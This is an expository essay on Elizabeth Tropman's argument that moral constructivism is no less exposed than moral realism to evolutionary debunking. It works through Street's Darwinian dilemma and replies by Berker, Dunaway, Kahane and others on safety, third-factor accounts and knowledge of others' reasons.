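# Elizabeth Tropman's argument that constructivism is as exposed to evolutionary debunking as moral realism

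## Street's Darwinian dilemma and the escape she claims for constructivism

Elizabeth Tropman is a philosopher at Colorado State University who writes on moral knowledge. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments* (2014), she disputes the claim that the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs is a problem for moral realists but not for constructivists.

An evolutionary debunking argument appeals to how we came to have our moral beliefs to deny that those beliefs amount to knowledge. Sharon Street (2006) presents the version at issue here in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that realists cannot acceptably explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truths they believe in, but that antirealists, including constructivists, can.

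### Valuing and value

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or whether the act is pious because they love it. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Selim Berker (2014) gives a secular version, asking whether our attitudes favour an act because we have reason to do it, or whether we have reason to do it because our attitudes favour it. A realist thinks that our reason to care for our children comes first and that, when all goes well, we recognise it when we judge that we have it. A constructivist thinks we have that reason because we value caring for them.

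Moral realism is the view that some moral facts hold independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Street uses "evaluative attitudes" broadly, to cover desires, approval and disapproval, the unreflective sense that something counts in favour of an act, and considered judgments about reasons. Antirealists can agree that a father who sees no reason to feed his son is wrong, so realism requires more than independence from one person's present opinion. Realists add that the father would be wrong even if nothing in his attitudes or anyone else's, now or after any amount of reflection, counted against his view. Street's argument concerns all reasons for action, moral or not. Russ Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, discusses only morality, and he defines realism as the view that the truth of moral beliefs does not depend on the attitudes of any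 agents, even idealised ones.

Constructivists, like realists, believe in moral facts, but they hold that these facts depend on what follows from the standpoint of agents who already value things. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, calls this the practical standpoint. One of her examples, which the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) sets out in steps, shows what "follows" means. If somebody judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way to do it, then she has a reason to board a plane. Her judgment and the facts together require it, even if she has not realised that there is no other way. Similarly, a mother who is set on her child's survival has a reason to give the child the one medicine that will save it, even if she believes the medicine is poison. Constructivists therefore accept that people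 can make moral mistakes, but they deny that any standard of correctness is independent of what agents value.

When constructivists say that moral facts hold because of our attitudes, they mean that facts about our attitudes at least partly ground every moral fact. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as a glass is half full in virtue of where the water stands. Grounding is not causation, and the difference matters here because evolution comes into the argument as a cause of our attitudes.

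Constructivists disagree about how much follows from valuing as such. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity, meaning the capacity for rationality, in herself and in everyone else. On her view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), a Mafioso cannot justify his conduct on universal principles and so fails as a rational agent. Street, a Humean constructivist, denies that valuing as such has this consequence. She thinks an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own contingent values, and that no values hold for all agents. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, whose aim was to make people suffer, would have reason to torture them. Similarly, on her view, a parent has reason to care for her child because she values the child, or values other things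 that require caring for the child, and a creature without such values might lack that reason without being mistaken.

### The influence of natural selection

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. A creature that felt its offspring's needs as a call to help would leave more descendants than one that took kinship as a reason to harm and attacked its own offspring, whose evaluative tendencies would die out with it. Human values are very roughly what this would lead us to expect. Across times and cultures, people judge that they owe more to their own children than to complete strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves good treatment in return. Street observes that the opposite judgments, such as that we have greater obligations to strangers than to our children or should return harm for kindness, are not among people's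 deepest convictions. Chimpanzees also seem to experience helping their offspring as in some way called for.

Street thinks selection worked on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel toward feeding its chicks. These tendencies, along with culture and reflection, shaped the judgments that people now affirm. She does not think selection installed the judgment about children ready-made. Animals looked after their young long before any of them could put a thought about reasons into words, and a fully formed judgment is not a plausible candidate for genetic inheritance. Her argument requires only that if the basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have been very different too, in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more as lions did, males might often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring,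 and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details of her evolutionary picture are speculative, and she makes the whole argument conditional on that picture being roughly right.

### The tracking account and the adaptive-link account

Given that premise, the realist has to say whether selection pushed our attitudes toward the independent moral truth. Street thinks a realist who says yes needs the tracking account, on which the ability to grasp moral truths spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Derek Parfit suggested something like it to her in correspondence, writing that perhaps selection favoured our responsiveness to reasons as it favoured speed in cheetahs. On this account, parents believe they have reason to care for their children because they do have such reason and because noticing it was an advantage.

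That is a claim about biological history, so it has to compete with other such claims. Street's alternative is the adaptive-link account, on which evaluative tendencies connect a circumstance to a response, much as a reflex connects touching a hot surface to withdrawing the hand. A parent who experiences a child's need as calling for help tends to help, which makes the child more likely to survive. This explanation does not depend on whether the parent's judgment is true.

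Street thinks the adaptive-link account wins "hands down" by ordinary scientific standards. It is simpler, since it does not posit independent moral truths, and clearer, because nobody has explained how grasping such a truth would have kept an ancestor alive. The dilemma does not extend to our beliefs about fires and predators. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, so we have to mention fires to explain why beliefs about them helped our ancestors survive, and the same is true of predators. Failing to notice an irreducible truth about reasons poses no such danger. For most organisms, an ability that used up resources to detect useless truths, such as the presence of very low-frequency electromagnetic waves (Street's example), would be a handicap.

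Street also thinks the adaptive-link account explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat members of an out-group worse than their own, though many of us now think that being in an out-group is no reason for worse treatment. A tendency toward a false judgment is hard to explain for someone who explains our values by their truth, but easy to explain if it directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The tracking theorist also can't explain why nobody makes certain judgments, such as that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it, except by saying that they are false.

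Realists have two obvious ways to resist. Some hold that moral facts are natural facts of a certain kind, in which case it may not be odd that our ancestors could detect them. Street replies that this only postpones the difficulty. To find out which natural facts are the moral ones, we have to rely on the evaluative judgments we already have, including the one about children, so the question of how selection influenced those judgments arises again. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) examines a reply that Timothy Williamson gave to this criticism in a 2025 book. Other realists may say that moral insight was never selected for but was a by-product of other abilities, much like our talent for astrophysics. Street finds it hard to believe that so specialised a capacity could be a fluke. She likens the idea to suggesting that the human eye, in its present form, was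 an accidental side effect of selection for something else. If the by-product instead grew out of some simpler ability to grasp moral truths, the realist still has to explain how that ability arose.

### If selection took no account of moral truth

Suppose instead that the realist answers no, and the selective pressures on our values had no relation to the moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, so that it might arrive, but only by chance. A vast range of things could logically have been worth pursuing, and the realist has to suppose that selection for reproductive success happened to leave us valuing the right ones. For example, our belief that we have reason to care for our children would be independently true only by coincidence, because creatures descended from a long line of successful parents would hold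 it whether or not it was true. Without such luck, most of our evaluative judgments are probably "off track".

Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it can correct them without relying on judgments that selection has also influenced. We can examine an evaluative judgment only by holding others fixed and checking whether it fits with them and with the non-evaluative facts. Someone who asks whether she is right to put her children first will consult her views about fairness, loyalty and suffering, and if selection distorted all our evaluative judgments, it distorted those views too. McKay (2023) defends a similar view in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that moral reflection is not in fact autonomous.

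Luck matters even if the belief about children is true, because knowledge takes more than true belief. A woman who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know what time it is. One proposal is that her belief is not safe. A belief is safe if a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false, and hers would have been false had she looked a few minutes later. If she learns that the clock has stopped, that information is a defeater, meaning that it removes her justification for the belief even though the belief is true. Debunkers think that a realist who learns that selection shaped her values without regard to moral truth is in much the same position as the woman who learns that the clock has stopped.

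Street maintains that the realist has only these two answers, because a truth wholly independent of our attitudes could be non-accidentally related to them only if selection tracked it. Defenders of third-factor accounts deny that such tracking is necessary. They hold that one natural fact both explains why a moral belief evolved and helps to make it true.

Even if every step of the dilemma holds, realism could still be true. The dilemma shows only that if realism is right, we probably have little or no moral knowledge. A realist could accept this scepticism and still believe in independent moral facts that nobody is in a position to know. To reach antirealism, Street needs the further premise that scepticism is false and that we do know, for example, that we have reason to care for our children. She more or less takes this for granted, calling the sceptical result "implausible" and "far-fetched".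 The premise also excludes nihilism, the view that there are no normative facts of any kind. Street's definition of antirealism includes nihilism, but nihilism too implies that we have no moral knowledge. Rejecting scepticism therefore leads to views on which moral facts exist and depend on us.

### How the constructivist is supposed to escape

Street also asks the antirealist how selection relates to moral truth. The antirealist replies that the two are related and leaves the causal part of the relation to scientists, accepting the adaptive-link account if they settle on it. The antirealist then adds a metaethical claim, that evaluative truth is a function of the attitudes we have, however we came to have them. Street's 2006 paper illustrates this with a constructivist view on which an agent has a reason if the judgment that she has it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state she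 would reach by testing her judgments against one another and the facts until they cohered. Street does not defend that view there; she argues for Humean constructivism in later papers.

In the example, selection and many other influences led us to value our children's lives. According to constructivism, we have reason to care for our children because that attitude survives scrutiny in light of everything else we value. The influences that shaped our attitudes therefore also shaped what is true, so the match between the truth and what selection would have led us to believe is not a coincidence, and constructivists don't have to suppose that our ancestors detected that truth.

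The tracking theorist and the constructivist both see a connection between selection and moral truth, but they disagree about which depends on which. The tracking theorist holds that moral truths already existed and that selection favoured those who could see them. According to the constructivist, causes produced our attitudes, and those attitudes in turn ground the moral truths. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. On her account, living things started to value because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they recognised anything.

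Street points out that her reasoning does not depend on Darwin. Any good causal explanation of our values would do, provided that it covered enough of them and did not mention independent moral truths, and the constructivist could accept it in the same way. However, the moral truths would still depend on what caused our values. If our ancestors had lived as lions do, and their descendants' attitudes had survived reflection, then on the Humean version of constructivism those descendants would have had different reasons from ours and been right about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humean constructivists do not find this sort of relativism alarming.

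## Tropman's argument that constructivism gains no advantage

If Street's escape works, constructivists can explain why many of our moral beliefs are true by saying that our attitudes helped to make them true. But those beliefs could still fall short of knowledge. Tropman concludes that evolutionary debunking arguments reveal no advantage for constructivism over realism. She adds that constructivists may find moral knowledge harder to explain than realists do, given the best response to these arguments open to people who believe in such knowledge.

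Neither conclusion implies that constructivism is false. The claim that constructivism has no advantage over realism is a comparison, and it would hold whether both views could explain moral knowledge or neither could. Tropman says only that constructivism "may" face greater difficulty, and a true theory can leave something hard to explain. Someone could accept both claims and remain a constructivist because she can't believe that anything would matter in a universe without valuers. She would only have to give up the popular argument that constructivism keeps most of what attracts people to realism while avoiding realism's problem about knowledge.

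Tropman states both conclusions in her abstract. The numbered steps for each conclusion are reconstructed from other philosophers' arguments about the same question, so her own steps may differ.

### True beliefs that are not knowledge

The claim that constructivism has no advantage might rest on the following argument:

1. Constructivists can explain why many of our moral beliefs are true.
2. A belief can be true, and can even guarantee its own truth, without being knowledge.
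3. So constructivists have to add something to explain how our moral beliefs are knowledge.
4. Whatever they add, realists can add too.
5. So debunking arguments give us no reason to prefer constructivism.

Berker gives the example of the belief that there are beliefs, which a person makes true just by holding it. But someone who held it for a bad reason, such as having read it in a horoscope, wouldn't know it. Berker thinks the constructivist's explanation of why our judgments match the truth has the same limitation. A parent's conviction that she ought to care for her child may help to make itself true, but that doesn't show that she holds it in a way that gives her knowledge.

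A believer can also lose knowledge while her belief stays true. Billy Dunaway (2018) gives an example in *Epistemological motivations for anti-realism*, which cites Tropman as one of the few philosophers to have questioned antirealism's supposed advantage. Suppose you believe that it is wrong to eat fish because fish feel pain, and then come across misleading evidence that they don't. You now have a defeater for your belief, even if constructivism is correct and the belief is true.

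A constructivist should resist the claim that realists can add whatever she adds. Street's complaint was that, on realism, any match between our values and the moral truth would be a coincidence, and good reasons or careful reflection may not help if we start from a coincidence. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge. Realists have an answer if a belief only has to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Suppose it is an independent truth that parents ought to care for their children, that this truth could not have been otherwise, and that humans could not easily have evolved to believe anything else. Then the belief is safe. Our ancestors might have evolved as lions did, but that possibility is remote, whereas the woman with the stopped clock could easily have looked at it a few minutes later and been wrong.

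The philosopher Kieran Setiya proposes a stricter condition, which also requires that the reliability of the believer's method be no accident. Realists may well fail to meet it. Dunaway doubts that the condition is necessary for knowledge, and he points out that it is unlikely to persuade realists, since it demands much more than the usual conditions for ruling out luck. A constructivist who relies on it has to defend it first.

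### Whether constructivists have anything to answer

A constructivist might instead say that debunking arguments don't apply to her view. Guy Kahane (2011), in a paper also called *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that they presuppose objectivism, the view that evaluative truths do not depend on our attitudes. On his analysis, a debunking argument has a causal premise, that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and an epistemic premise, that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. For example, a belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified because the coin has no connection with the truth.

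Kahane thinks the epistemic premise makes sense for evaluative beliefs only if there is an independent truth that the process could fail to track. According to antirealists, our ultimate concerns are the source of value and no further standard makes them correct or incorrect, so evolution can't have made them mistaken. He admits that this has odd implications. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer support utilitarianism with an evolutionary explanation of why people think it worse to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Kahane thinks an objectivist should take their argument seriously, but that Bernard Williams, who rejected both objectivism and utilitarianism, had no reason to be impressed by it. A person could therefore protect her moral beliefs from debunking just by changing her mind about metaethics.

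Kahane is persuasive about ultimate concerns, but most moral beliefs are not ultimate concerns. Constructivists hold that a belief can be false by the standard of the believer's own deeper values, and a process can fail to track that standard too. One of Kahane's examples of bias is a doting mother who would find her son's behaviour admirable whatever he did. Suppose he cheats his customers, and honesty matters more to her than anything in favour of what he did. A constructivist should say that her belief is false, and that her fondness would have produced it whether or not it fitted her deeper values. This is a debunking argument that doesn't appeal to independent moral facts.

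Natural selection could affect beliefs in the same way as the mother's fondness. Someone who values fairness above all might still believe that outsiders deserve less, because of an evolved tendency to favour her own group. If constructivism is true, she is mistaken, and learning where the belief came from gives her grounds to doubt it.

So Kahane's point does help constructivists, because unlike realists, they don't have to worry that all their deepest values are wrong at once. If Tropman means to deny this, she goes too far. But constructivists still have to explain how people know which of their more particular moral beliefs fit those values.

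### The best reply to debunking

Tropman's claim that constructivists may have more difficulty depends on what the best reply to debunking is. Her abstract does not describe that reply, but her other work suggests a candidate. Colorado State University lists moral intuitionism among her research interests, and Philosophie.ch lists *Self-Evidence and A Priori Moral Knowledge* (2012) among her publications. Intuitionists think that we can know some moral truths by understanding and thinking about them, without inferring them from anything else. Someone with this view could reply that what matters is why a person holds a moral belief now, not what first inclined humans to hold it.

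Kahane describes a case with this structure. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to those views, it might also have led him to look for good reasons for them, and he might have kept the views because of those reasons. Similarly, selection may have inclined us to think that cruelty is wrong, but we may still know that it is wrong because we have thought about what it is like for its victims. McKay calls the reply from rational reflection influential, though he rejects it.

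If this is the best reply, the argument that constructivists have more difficulty might go as follows:

1. We can have moral knowledge by thinking about the acts we judge, whatever inclined us to judge them as we do.
2. When we think about an act, we mostly attend to the act itself, for example to how much it hurts someone.
3. Realists can say that the hurt is what makes the act wrong, so that we are attending to what makes our belief true.
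4. Constructivists have to say that the hurt makes the act wrong only given certain facts about our attitudes, and we mostly don't attend to those facts.
5. So constructivists have to explain something that realists don't, which is how attending to the act can show us what follows from our attitudes.

A mother sees that her baby is hungry and concludes that she ought to feed it. A realist can say that the baby's hunger gives her a reason and that she has noticed it. According to a Humean constructivist, the hunger gives her a reason only because she cares about the baby and feeding it doesn't conflict with anything she values more deeply, neither of which she has thought about.

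A constructivist can answer that she doesn't need to think about her attitudes because she already uses them to reason. When the mother weighs the baby's hunger against her own need for sleep, she is testing one judgment from the standpoint of her others, and constructivists believe that this kind of test determines what she ought to do. This is a good answer when people test their judgments thoroughly, but often they don't.

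The reply from reflection also has a weakness that is a bigger problem for realists than for constructivists. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so if he is going to count grass, he should count all the grass in the world. Following this advice would make him more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Kahane uses the example against Singer, who thinks reason can take us from an evolved concern for our relatives to an impartial concern for everyone. If our original concern is unjustified, extending it by reasoning doesn't justify it. Realists therefore need reflection to correct or replace their starting points. A Humean constructivist needs less from it, because on her view a person's deepest values don't have to match anything else.

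Tropman does not think that every realist can explain moral knowledge. Philosophie.ch lists her *Why Cornell Moral Realism Cannot Provide an Adequate Account of Moral Knowledge* (2014). Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural properties and that we learn about them in roughly the way scientists learn about the properties they study.

### Scrutiny and safety

Dunaway's argument starts from the fact that people often don't test their moral beliefs. On the simplest constructivist view he considers, my believing that I ought to do something makes it true that I ought to do it. My beliefs about what I ought to do would then always be safe, because they could not be false. But it is hard to accept that I could never be wrong about this, and the simple view also leads to contradictions.

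An example of Street's, which Berker discusses, shows how. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason, meaning reason that settles the matter, to eat the bowl of chili in front of her. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She is fatally allergic to peanuts and doesn't know that the chili contains them. If each judgment made itself true, and also gave her conclusive reason to do whatever it required in the circumstances, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it, which is impossible.

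Street's solution is to give priority to the judgment Beth holds more deeply. On Street's view, Beth's judgment that she has conclusive reason to do something makes itself true only if doing it doesn't conflict with anything she more deeply judges she has reason to do. Beth cares more about a long life than about lunch, so her judgment about the chili is false.

Now suppose that the cook forgot the peanuts. Beth's judgment that she should eat the chili is true, but she would have made the same judgment if the cook had remembered them, and it would have been false. Her judgment isn't safe, so she doesn't know that she should eat the chili. A realist would also say that she was lucky, since nearly everyone agrees that whether she should eat the chili depends on whether it would kill her. The case is therefore not a special problem for constructivists.

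A different variation does raise a problem for constructivists in particular. Suppose that the chili is harmless but contains beef, and that Beth has recently begun to care about cattle. She decides on impulse that she should eat it, without considering her new concern. She still cares slightly more about the meal, so on Street's view her judgment is true. But if she had seen a documentary about slaughterhouses the night before, she might have cared slightly more about the cattle and still made the same impulsive judgment, which would then have been false. A realist can deny that the truth about eating beef depends on how Beth felt about a documentary. Realists who think that basic moral truths are fixed have to worry only that our beliefs could easily have been different. Constructivists also have to worry that the truth could have been different and that our beliefs might not have changed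 to match.

Dunaway thinks constructivists in general face this tension. If a belief makes itself true only when it would survive ideal scrutiny, a person whose belief would survive could easily have held one that would not, so her belief isn't safe. If constructivists drop the requirement of scrutiny, our beliefs about what we ought to do are safe, but only because we can hardly ever be wrong. Dunaway also considers a version on which moral truth depends on what a person would believe if all her beliefs had survived scrutiny, much like the view Street used as an illustration in 2006. He thinks this version makes knowledge even harder to explain, because the person may not actually hold the beliefs that determine the truth.

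Some moral beliefs may be more secure than Beth's. A parent's belief that she ought to care for her child might survive scrutiny in any situation that could easily have arisen. Even if she never examined the belief, it might be the one she would have held after examining it. Dunaway accepts that beliefs like this can be safe. But he says it is no surprise that some moral beliefs are safe in special circumstances, and that constructivists gain an advantage only if constructivism explains why we often have safe moral beliefs. In the parent's case, the explanation may be that selection made attachment to children deep and widespread, and realists can say that too. Still, the example limits Dunaway's argument, which threatens beliefs about matters on which our values are closely balanced much more than it threatens our firmest moral convictions.

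Dunaway (2021) argues that realists face a similar risk. He thinks a plausible realism should imply that "ought" has a stable meaning, so that communities who use the word somewhat differently are still talking about the same thing. But if its meaning stays the same while its use varies, people who could easily have used it a little differently could easily have had false beliefs. Dunaway thinks this leaves realists with significant scepticism, though only about precise moral beliefs. On this view, a person might know that she ought to give to charity but not that she ought to give exactly a tenth of her income. If realism and constructivism both leave some moral beliefs unsafe, constructivists may have no more trouble than realists in explaining moral knowledge, which weakens Tropman's suggestion that they have more.

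### Knowing what makes a moral belief true

Constructivists could try to avoid the problem about safety by treating moral knowledge as a kind of self-knowledge. Dunaway finds a suggestion like this in Karl Schafer's work. On this view, if I know that I believe I ought to do something, and that my belief survives scrutiny, then I know that I ought to do it. In general, knowing the grounds of a moral fact would be enough for knowing the fact. This would help constructivists a great deal, because Street's dilemma does not threaten our beliefs about our own psychology. I could also know what other people ought to do, since I can find out what they value.

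Knowledge does not generally work this way. A chess position is checkmate because of where the pieces stand and what the rules are, but a beginner can know both without realising that it is checkmate. Dunaway's objection concerns safety. Suppose that Beth believes she ought to skip the chili and knows that this belief survives scrutiny. Then she could not easily have been wrong about whether it survives. But she could easily have failed to consider that question, and in some of those cases she would still have had a false opinion about whether to eat the chili. So her belief about what she ought to do is not safe, even though her belief about her own psychology is.

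A constructivist can repair the suggestion by requiring Beth to infer the moral conclusion. She would note that her judgment survives scrutiny, add the constructivist principle that such judgments are true, and conclude that she ought to skip the chili. Berker finds this a bizarre picture of how people know their own reasons. Beth would first have to judge, without knowing, that she ought to skip the chili, and would come to know it only by inferring it from the fact that she had judged it. This account also couldn't explain most people's moral knowledge, because most people have never heard of constructivism.

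Dunaway replies that realists can reason in the same way. A realist who knows that causing needless pain makes an act wrong, and sees that a particular act does so, can infer that the act is wrong. A constructivist might say that the realist's principle is harder to know than her own. Dunaway doubts this, because constructivism conflicts with much ordinary moral thought. Most people would find it easier to believe that causing needless pain makes an act wrong than that it does so only for people whose values count against causing such pain.

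## Whether the constructivist's own principle can be debunked

Constructivists explain why many of our moral beliefs are true with a principle about how attitudes ground moral facts. But people's belief in that principle also has causes, and someone could ask whether those causes led them to the truth. Berker argues that Street's objections to the best realist explanation of moral knowledge apply equally to her own. He therefore agrees with Tropman that debunking arguments give constructivism no advantage, though his argument mostly doesn't rely on the difference between true belief and knowledge.

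### Two grounding claims

Street used the constructivist principle to settle the case of Beth's chili. It holds that an agent's judgment that she has conclusive reason to do something makes itself true unless doing it conflicts with something she judges more deeply. Berker compares this principle with a third-factor account. Street claimed that only a tracking account could connect selection with independent moral truths. Berker replies that two things can match because both depend on a third. Suppose a colleague tells you that she intends to stay home sick tomorrow, and you believe she will. Your belief doesn't cause her absence, and her absence can't cause a belief you had the day before. But your belief isn't true by coincidence, because her intention explains both the belief and the absence.

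A third-factor account has the same structure, except that one of the two links is grounding instead of causation. Robert Nozick suggested something similar in 1981. He thought that ethical behaviour, such as helping one's children, spreads one's genes because of the same features that make it ethical.

Skarsaune gives an account of this kind in *Darwin and Moral Realism*. He starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Selection favoured creatures that enjoyed nutritious food, sex and their children's welfare, because they pursued these things more vigorously. People also tend to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good, then selection led us to value good things without anyone having to detect a moral truth, and if our ancestors had come to enjoy different things, those things would usually have been good instead. If pleasure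 is not usually good, Skarsaune thinks many or most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false, and that realists can admit this without embarrassment.

The account doesn't cover evolved tendencies that have little to do with pleasure or pain, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse. Skarsaune replies that these tendencies have a weaker hold on us, since most people he knows reject treating outsiders worse. Street might also deny that the account is realist. She thinks a sensation is painful only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to avoid it, and she counts that inclination as an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune answers that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel meant to exclude only dependence on our beliefs and judgments, not dependence on attitudes like this.

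Street, as a constructivist, and the third-factor realist can accept the same causal story, including the adaptive-link account. Each then adds a claim about what in the story grounds a moral fact. The realist says it is something early in the story, such as an act's being pleasant, and the constructivist says it is the judgment the story ends with. Berker sees no reason why this difference should make the constructivist's claim easier to defend.

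### Street's objections to third-factor accounts

One of Street's objections is that her dilemma recurs, as it did for realists who identify moral facts with natural facts. If a realist says that pleasure grounds reasons, Street can ask how selection's influence on that judgment relates to the truth about what grounds reasons. It is even harder to believe that our ancestors left more descendants because they grasped such truths.

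Street's other objection is that third-factor accounts are "trivially question-begging". A realist who says that selection led us to value survival and that survival really is valuable has only repeated that our values match the truth. Street doesn't reject every circular defence of a human ability. We can explain why we perceive solid objects accurately in the same way as she explained our beliefs about fires and predators. We learned the facts in that explanation partly through perception, but Street thinks the explanation still gives us reason to trust perception. Someone who sees six chairs, notes that her ability to see them evolved, and concludes that the ability is reliable has given no such reason, and Street thinks third-factor accounts are no better.

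Berker argues that both objections apply to the constructivist principle. Attitudes might ground reasons in many conceivable ways, and Street has to explain why creatures with our history would have found the right one. Constructivists may not assume that unopposed judgments ground reasons if realists may not assume that pleasure does. Shafer-Landau made a similar point in 2012, arguing that constructivists need to know the correct "constructive function", which derives moral standards from people's attitudes. He objects that Street never considers whether distorting evolutionary pressures might explain her own preference for constructivism. If constructivists can identify the correct function by reflecting on moral concepts, he sees no compelling reason why realists couldn't identify moral standards in the same way.

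A constructivist might reply that selection is unlikely to have influenced anyone's views about metaethics. Berker agrees that the dilemma is weaker when it concerns grounding. Believing that you should feed a baby *because* it is hungry needn't motivate you more than the separate beliefs that it is hungry and that you should feed it, so it is unclear why selection would have favoured the first belief. He suggests that we can judge what grounds what using a general ability to reason about such things. But realists can say the same about their own grounding claims.

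Berker also thinks Street misclassifies third-factor accounts. They combine many specific claims about reasons into an explanation of why we are reliable, much as the explanation of perception combines many claims about causes. He doubts that either explanation gives us reason to trust the ability it relies on. If we read in a history book of unknown origin that people carefully checked books like it and destroyed the inaccurate ones, he thinks this would give us no reason to trust the book.

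That seems too harsh on perception, since our senses could have given us evidence against their own reliability and mostly haven't. But Berker's comparison needs only the weaker claim that third-factor accounts are no more circular than the explanation of perception. In his view, nobody has shown that our most basic abilities are reliable without using them, and making moral facts depend on our attitudes doesn't help.

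### Other people's reasons

Even if the constructivist principle is true and we know it, it directly explains only why people are often right about their own reasons. You don't have a reason to do something just because I judge that you do. According to Humean constructivism, your reasons depend on your attitudes, which are as independent of my mind as a realist's moral facts are. Berker adds that my own past and future reasons are also independent of what I judge now, since they depend on my judgments at those times.

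Sometimes this is the right result. In *Le constructivisme humien et les raisons des autres*, Aubé Beaudoin (2019) imagines that Albert loves basketball and knows he has a reason to be in front of his television when a game starts. He doesn't know whether his neighbour has the same reason, and a theory of reasons shouldn't imply that he does. But suppose Albert sees a child drowning in a river while his neighbour stands close by, able to save the child without risk. Albert seems to know that his neighbour ought to save the child, even if he knows nothing about his neighbour's values. A realist can explain this by saying that anyone in the neighbour's position has a reason to help, but a Humean constructivist needs another explanation.

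Street might appeal to shared evolutionary history. If the causes that gave Albert his values gave his neighbour similar ones, then Albert can work out his neighbour's moral reasons by working out his own. Berker thinks this would require more agreement about reasons than we find, given how persistently people disagree. He also thinks it wouldn't explain how we can judge the reasons of agents who don't share our history, including the imaginary agents in Street's arguments.

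Aubé Beaudoin finds neither answer decisive. People with the same values can disagree because they have different information, reason badly or let self-interest influence them. He expects that even imaginary agents who value only human life would disagree about whether to divert the runaway trolley. Street knows the reasons of her imaginary agents because she has stipulated their values. A constructivist can admit that we might judge badly if we actually met such agents.

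He thinks biology raises more serious obstacles. Biologists now demand strong evidence before they call a trait an adaptation, and such evidence is hard to find for particular human values. Aversion to incest may be the best documented case. People who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim avoid marrying one another even when unrelated, and in Taiwan, marriages between a son and a girl his family had adopted in childhood often ended in divorce. But specialists still disagree about whether the aversion is an adaptation.

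Selection can also maintain differences between people. Aubé Beaudoin cites a study in which people with different variants of an oxytocin receptor gene differed in how often they gave utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. People who share a value may also hold it with different strength, as when one person cares much more than another about punishing cheats. If the weight of a reason depends on how strongly the agent holds the relevant value, people with the same values may still have conclusive reason to do different things.

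Aubé Beaudoin therefore proposes two changes to the reply. The first is to appeal to cultural as well as biological causes of shared values. All societies have to secure cooperation and distribute resources, so many of them may have independently adopted norms against murder and theft. The second is to deny that the weight of a reason is proportional to the strength of the value behind it.

The appeal to culture is plausible, and it would explain why Albert is usually right about his neighbours. Giving up proportionality would be harder for Street, because her principle resolves conflicts in favour of the judgment the agent holds more deeply, and she thinks depth depends partly on strength. If the neighbour values the child's life but values keeping his clothes dry more deeply, then on Street's principle he does not have conclusive reason to jump in.

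Albert could instead find out what his neighbour values and use the constructivist principle to infer what his neighbour ought to do. Berker replies, much as Dunaway does about Beth, that realists can draw such inferences from their own principles, provided that these link reasons to facts Albert can observe. Albert would also still have to know that the constructivist principle is true.

### Whether constructivism follows from every standpoint

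Street denies that her principle depends on the values selection gave us. She imagines an alien investigator who has the concept of a reason but makes entirely different evaluative judgments from ours. The alien considers the same arguments, including the Darwinian dilemma, and arrives at the same metaethical view. If the alien could do this whatever values it started with, then selection's influence on our values can't have misled us about constructivism. Berker finds a stronger claim in Street's later work, that constructivism follows from the standpoint of every agent who values anything.

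Berker objects that this doesn't answer the charge of begging the question. Even if constructivism follows from everyone's standpoint, that makes it true only if truths about reasons are whatever follows from people's standpoints, which is what realists deny. He compares Street to someone whose theory implies that begging the question is not a fallacy, and who defends the theory by saying that it is true because it's true. That person has done nothing wrong by the theory's standards, but has still begged the question.

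He also doubts that the alien could reach antirealism without sharing any of our normative judgments. The Darwinian dilemma relies on judgments about what makes one explanation better than another and about whether our beliefs have to track the truth. Street also accepts that the dilemma has to outweigh antirealism's counterintuitive implications, including the implication that an ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people. If the alien were more certain that this implication is false than of any other normative claim, it would not be committed to antirealism.

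Berker's remaining objection concerns Street's argument for Humean constructivism in particular. In a case like that of the traveller to Rome, Street moves from the claim that the traveller has a reason to fly *by her own lights* to the claim that she *has* a reason to fly. Berker tests this step on judgments about someone else. If the traveller judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then by her lights he has a reason to fly, but she may be wrong about him. So the step from what holds by someone's lights to what is true needs an argument. Street's account of depth also needs an argument. She says that a judgment's depth depends on how strongly a person holds it and how central it is to her other judgments, but two people could disagree about how to combine these factors without either misunderstanding what a reason is.

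The principle would be safe from these objections if it were a conceptual truth, which anyone with the concept of a reason would be committed to. Berker thinks no claim about which natural facts ground normative facts is a conceptual truth, and he reports that Street no longer thinks her principle is one. But he also thinks it is unfair to demand conceptual truths here. Causation might conceivably have worked in many other ways, and biologists can't rule out the alternatives on conceptual grounds, but nobody rejects evolutionary biology for that reason.

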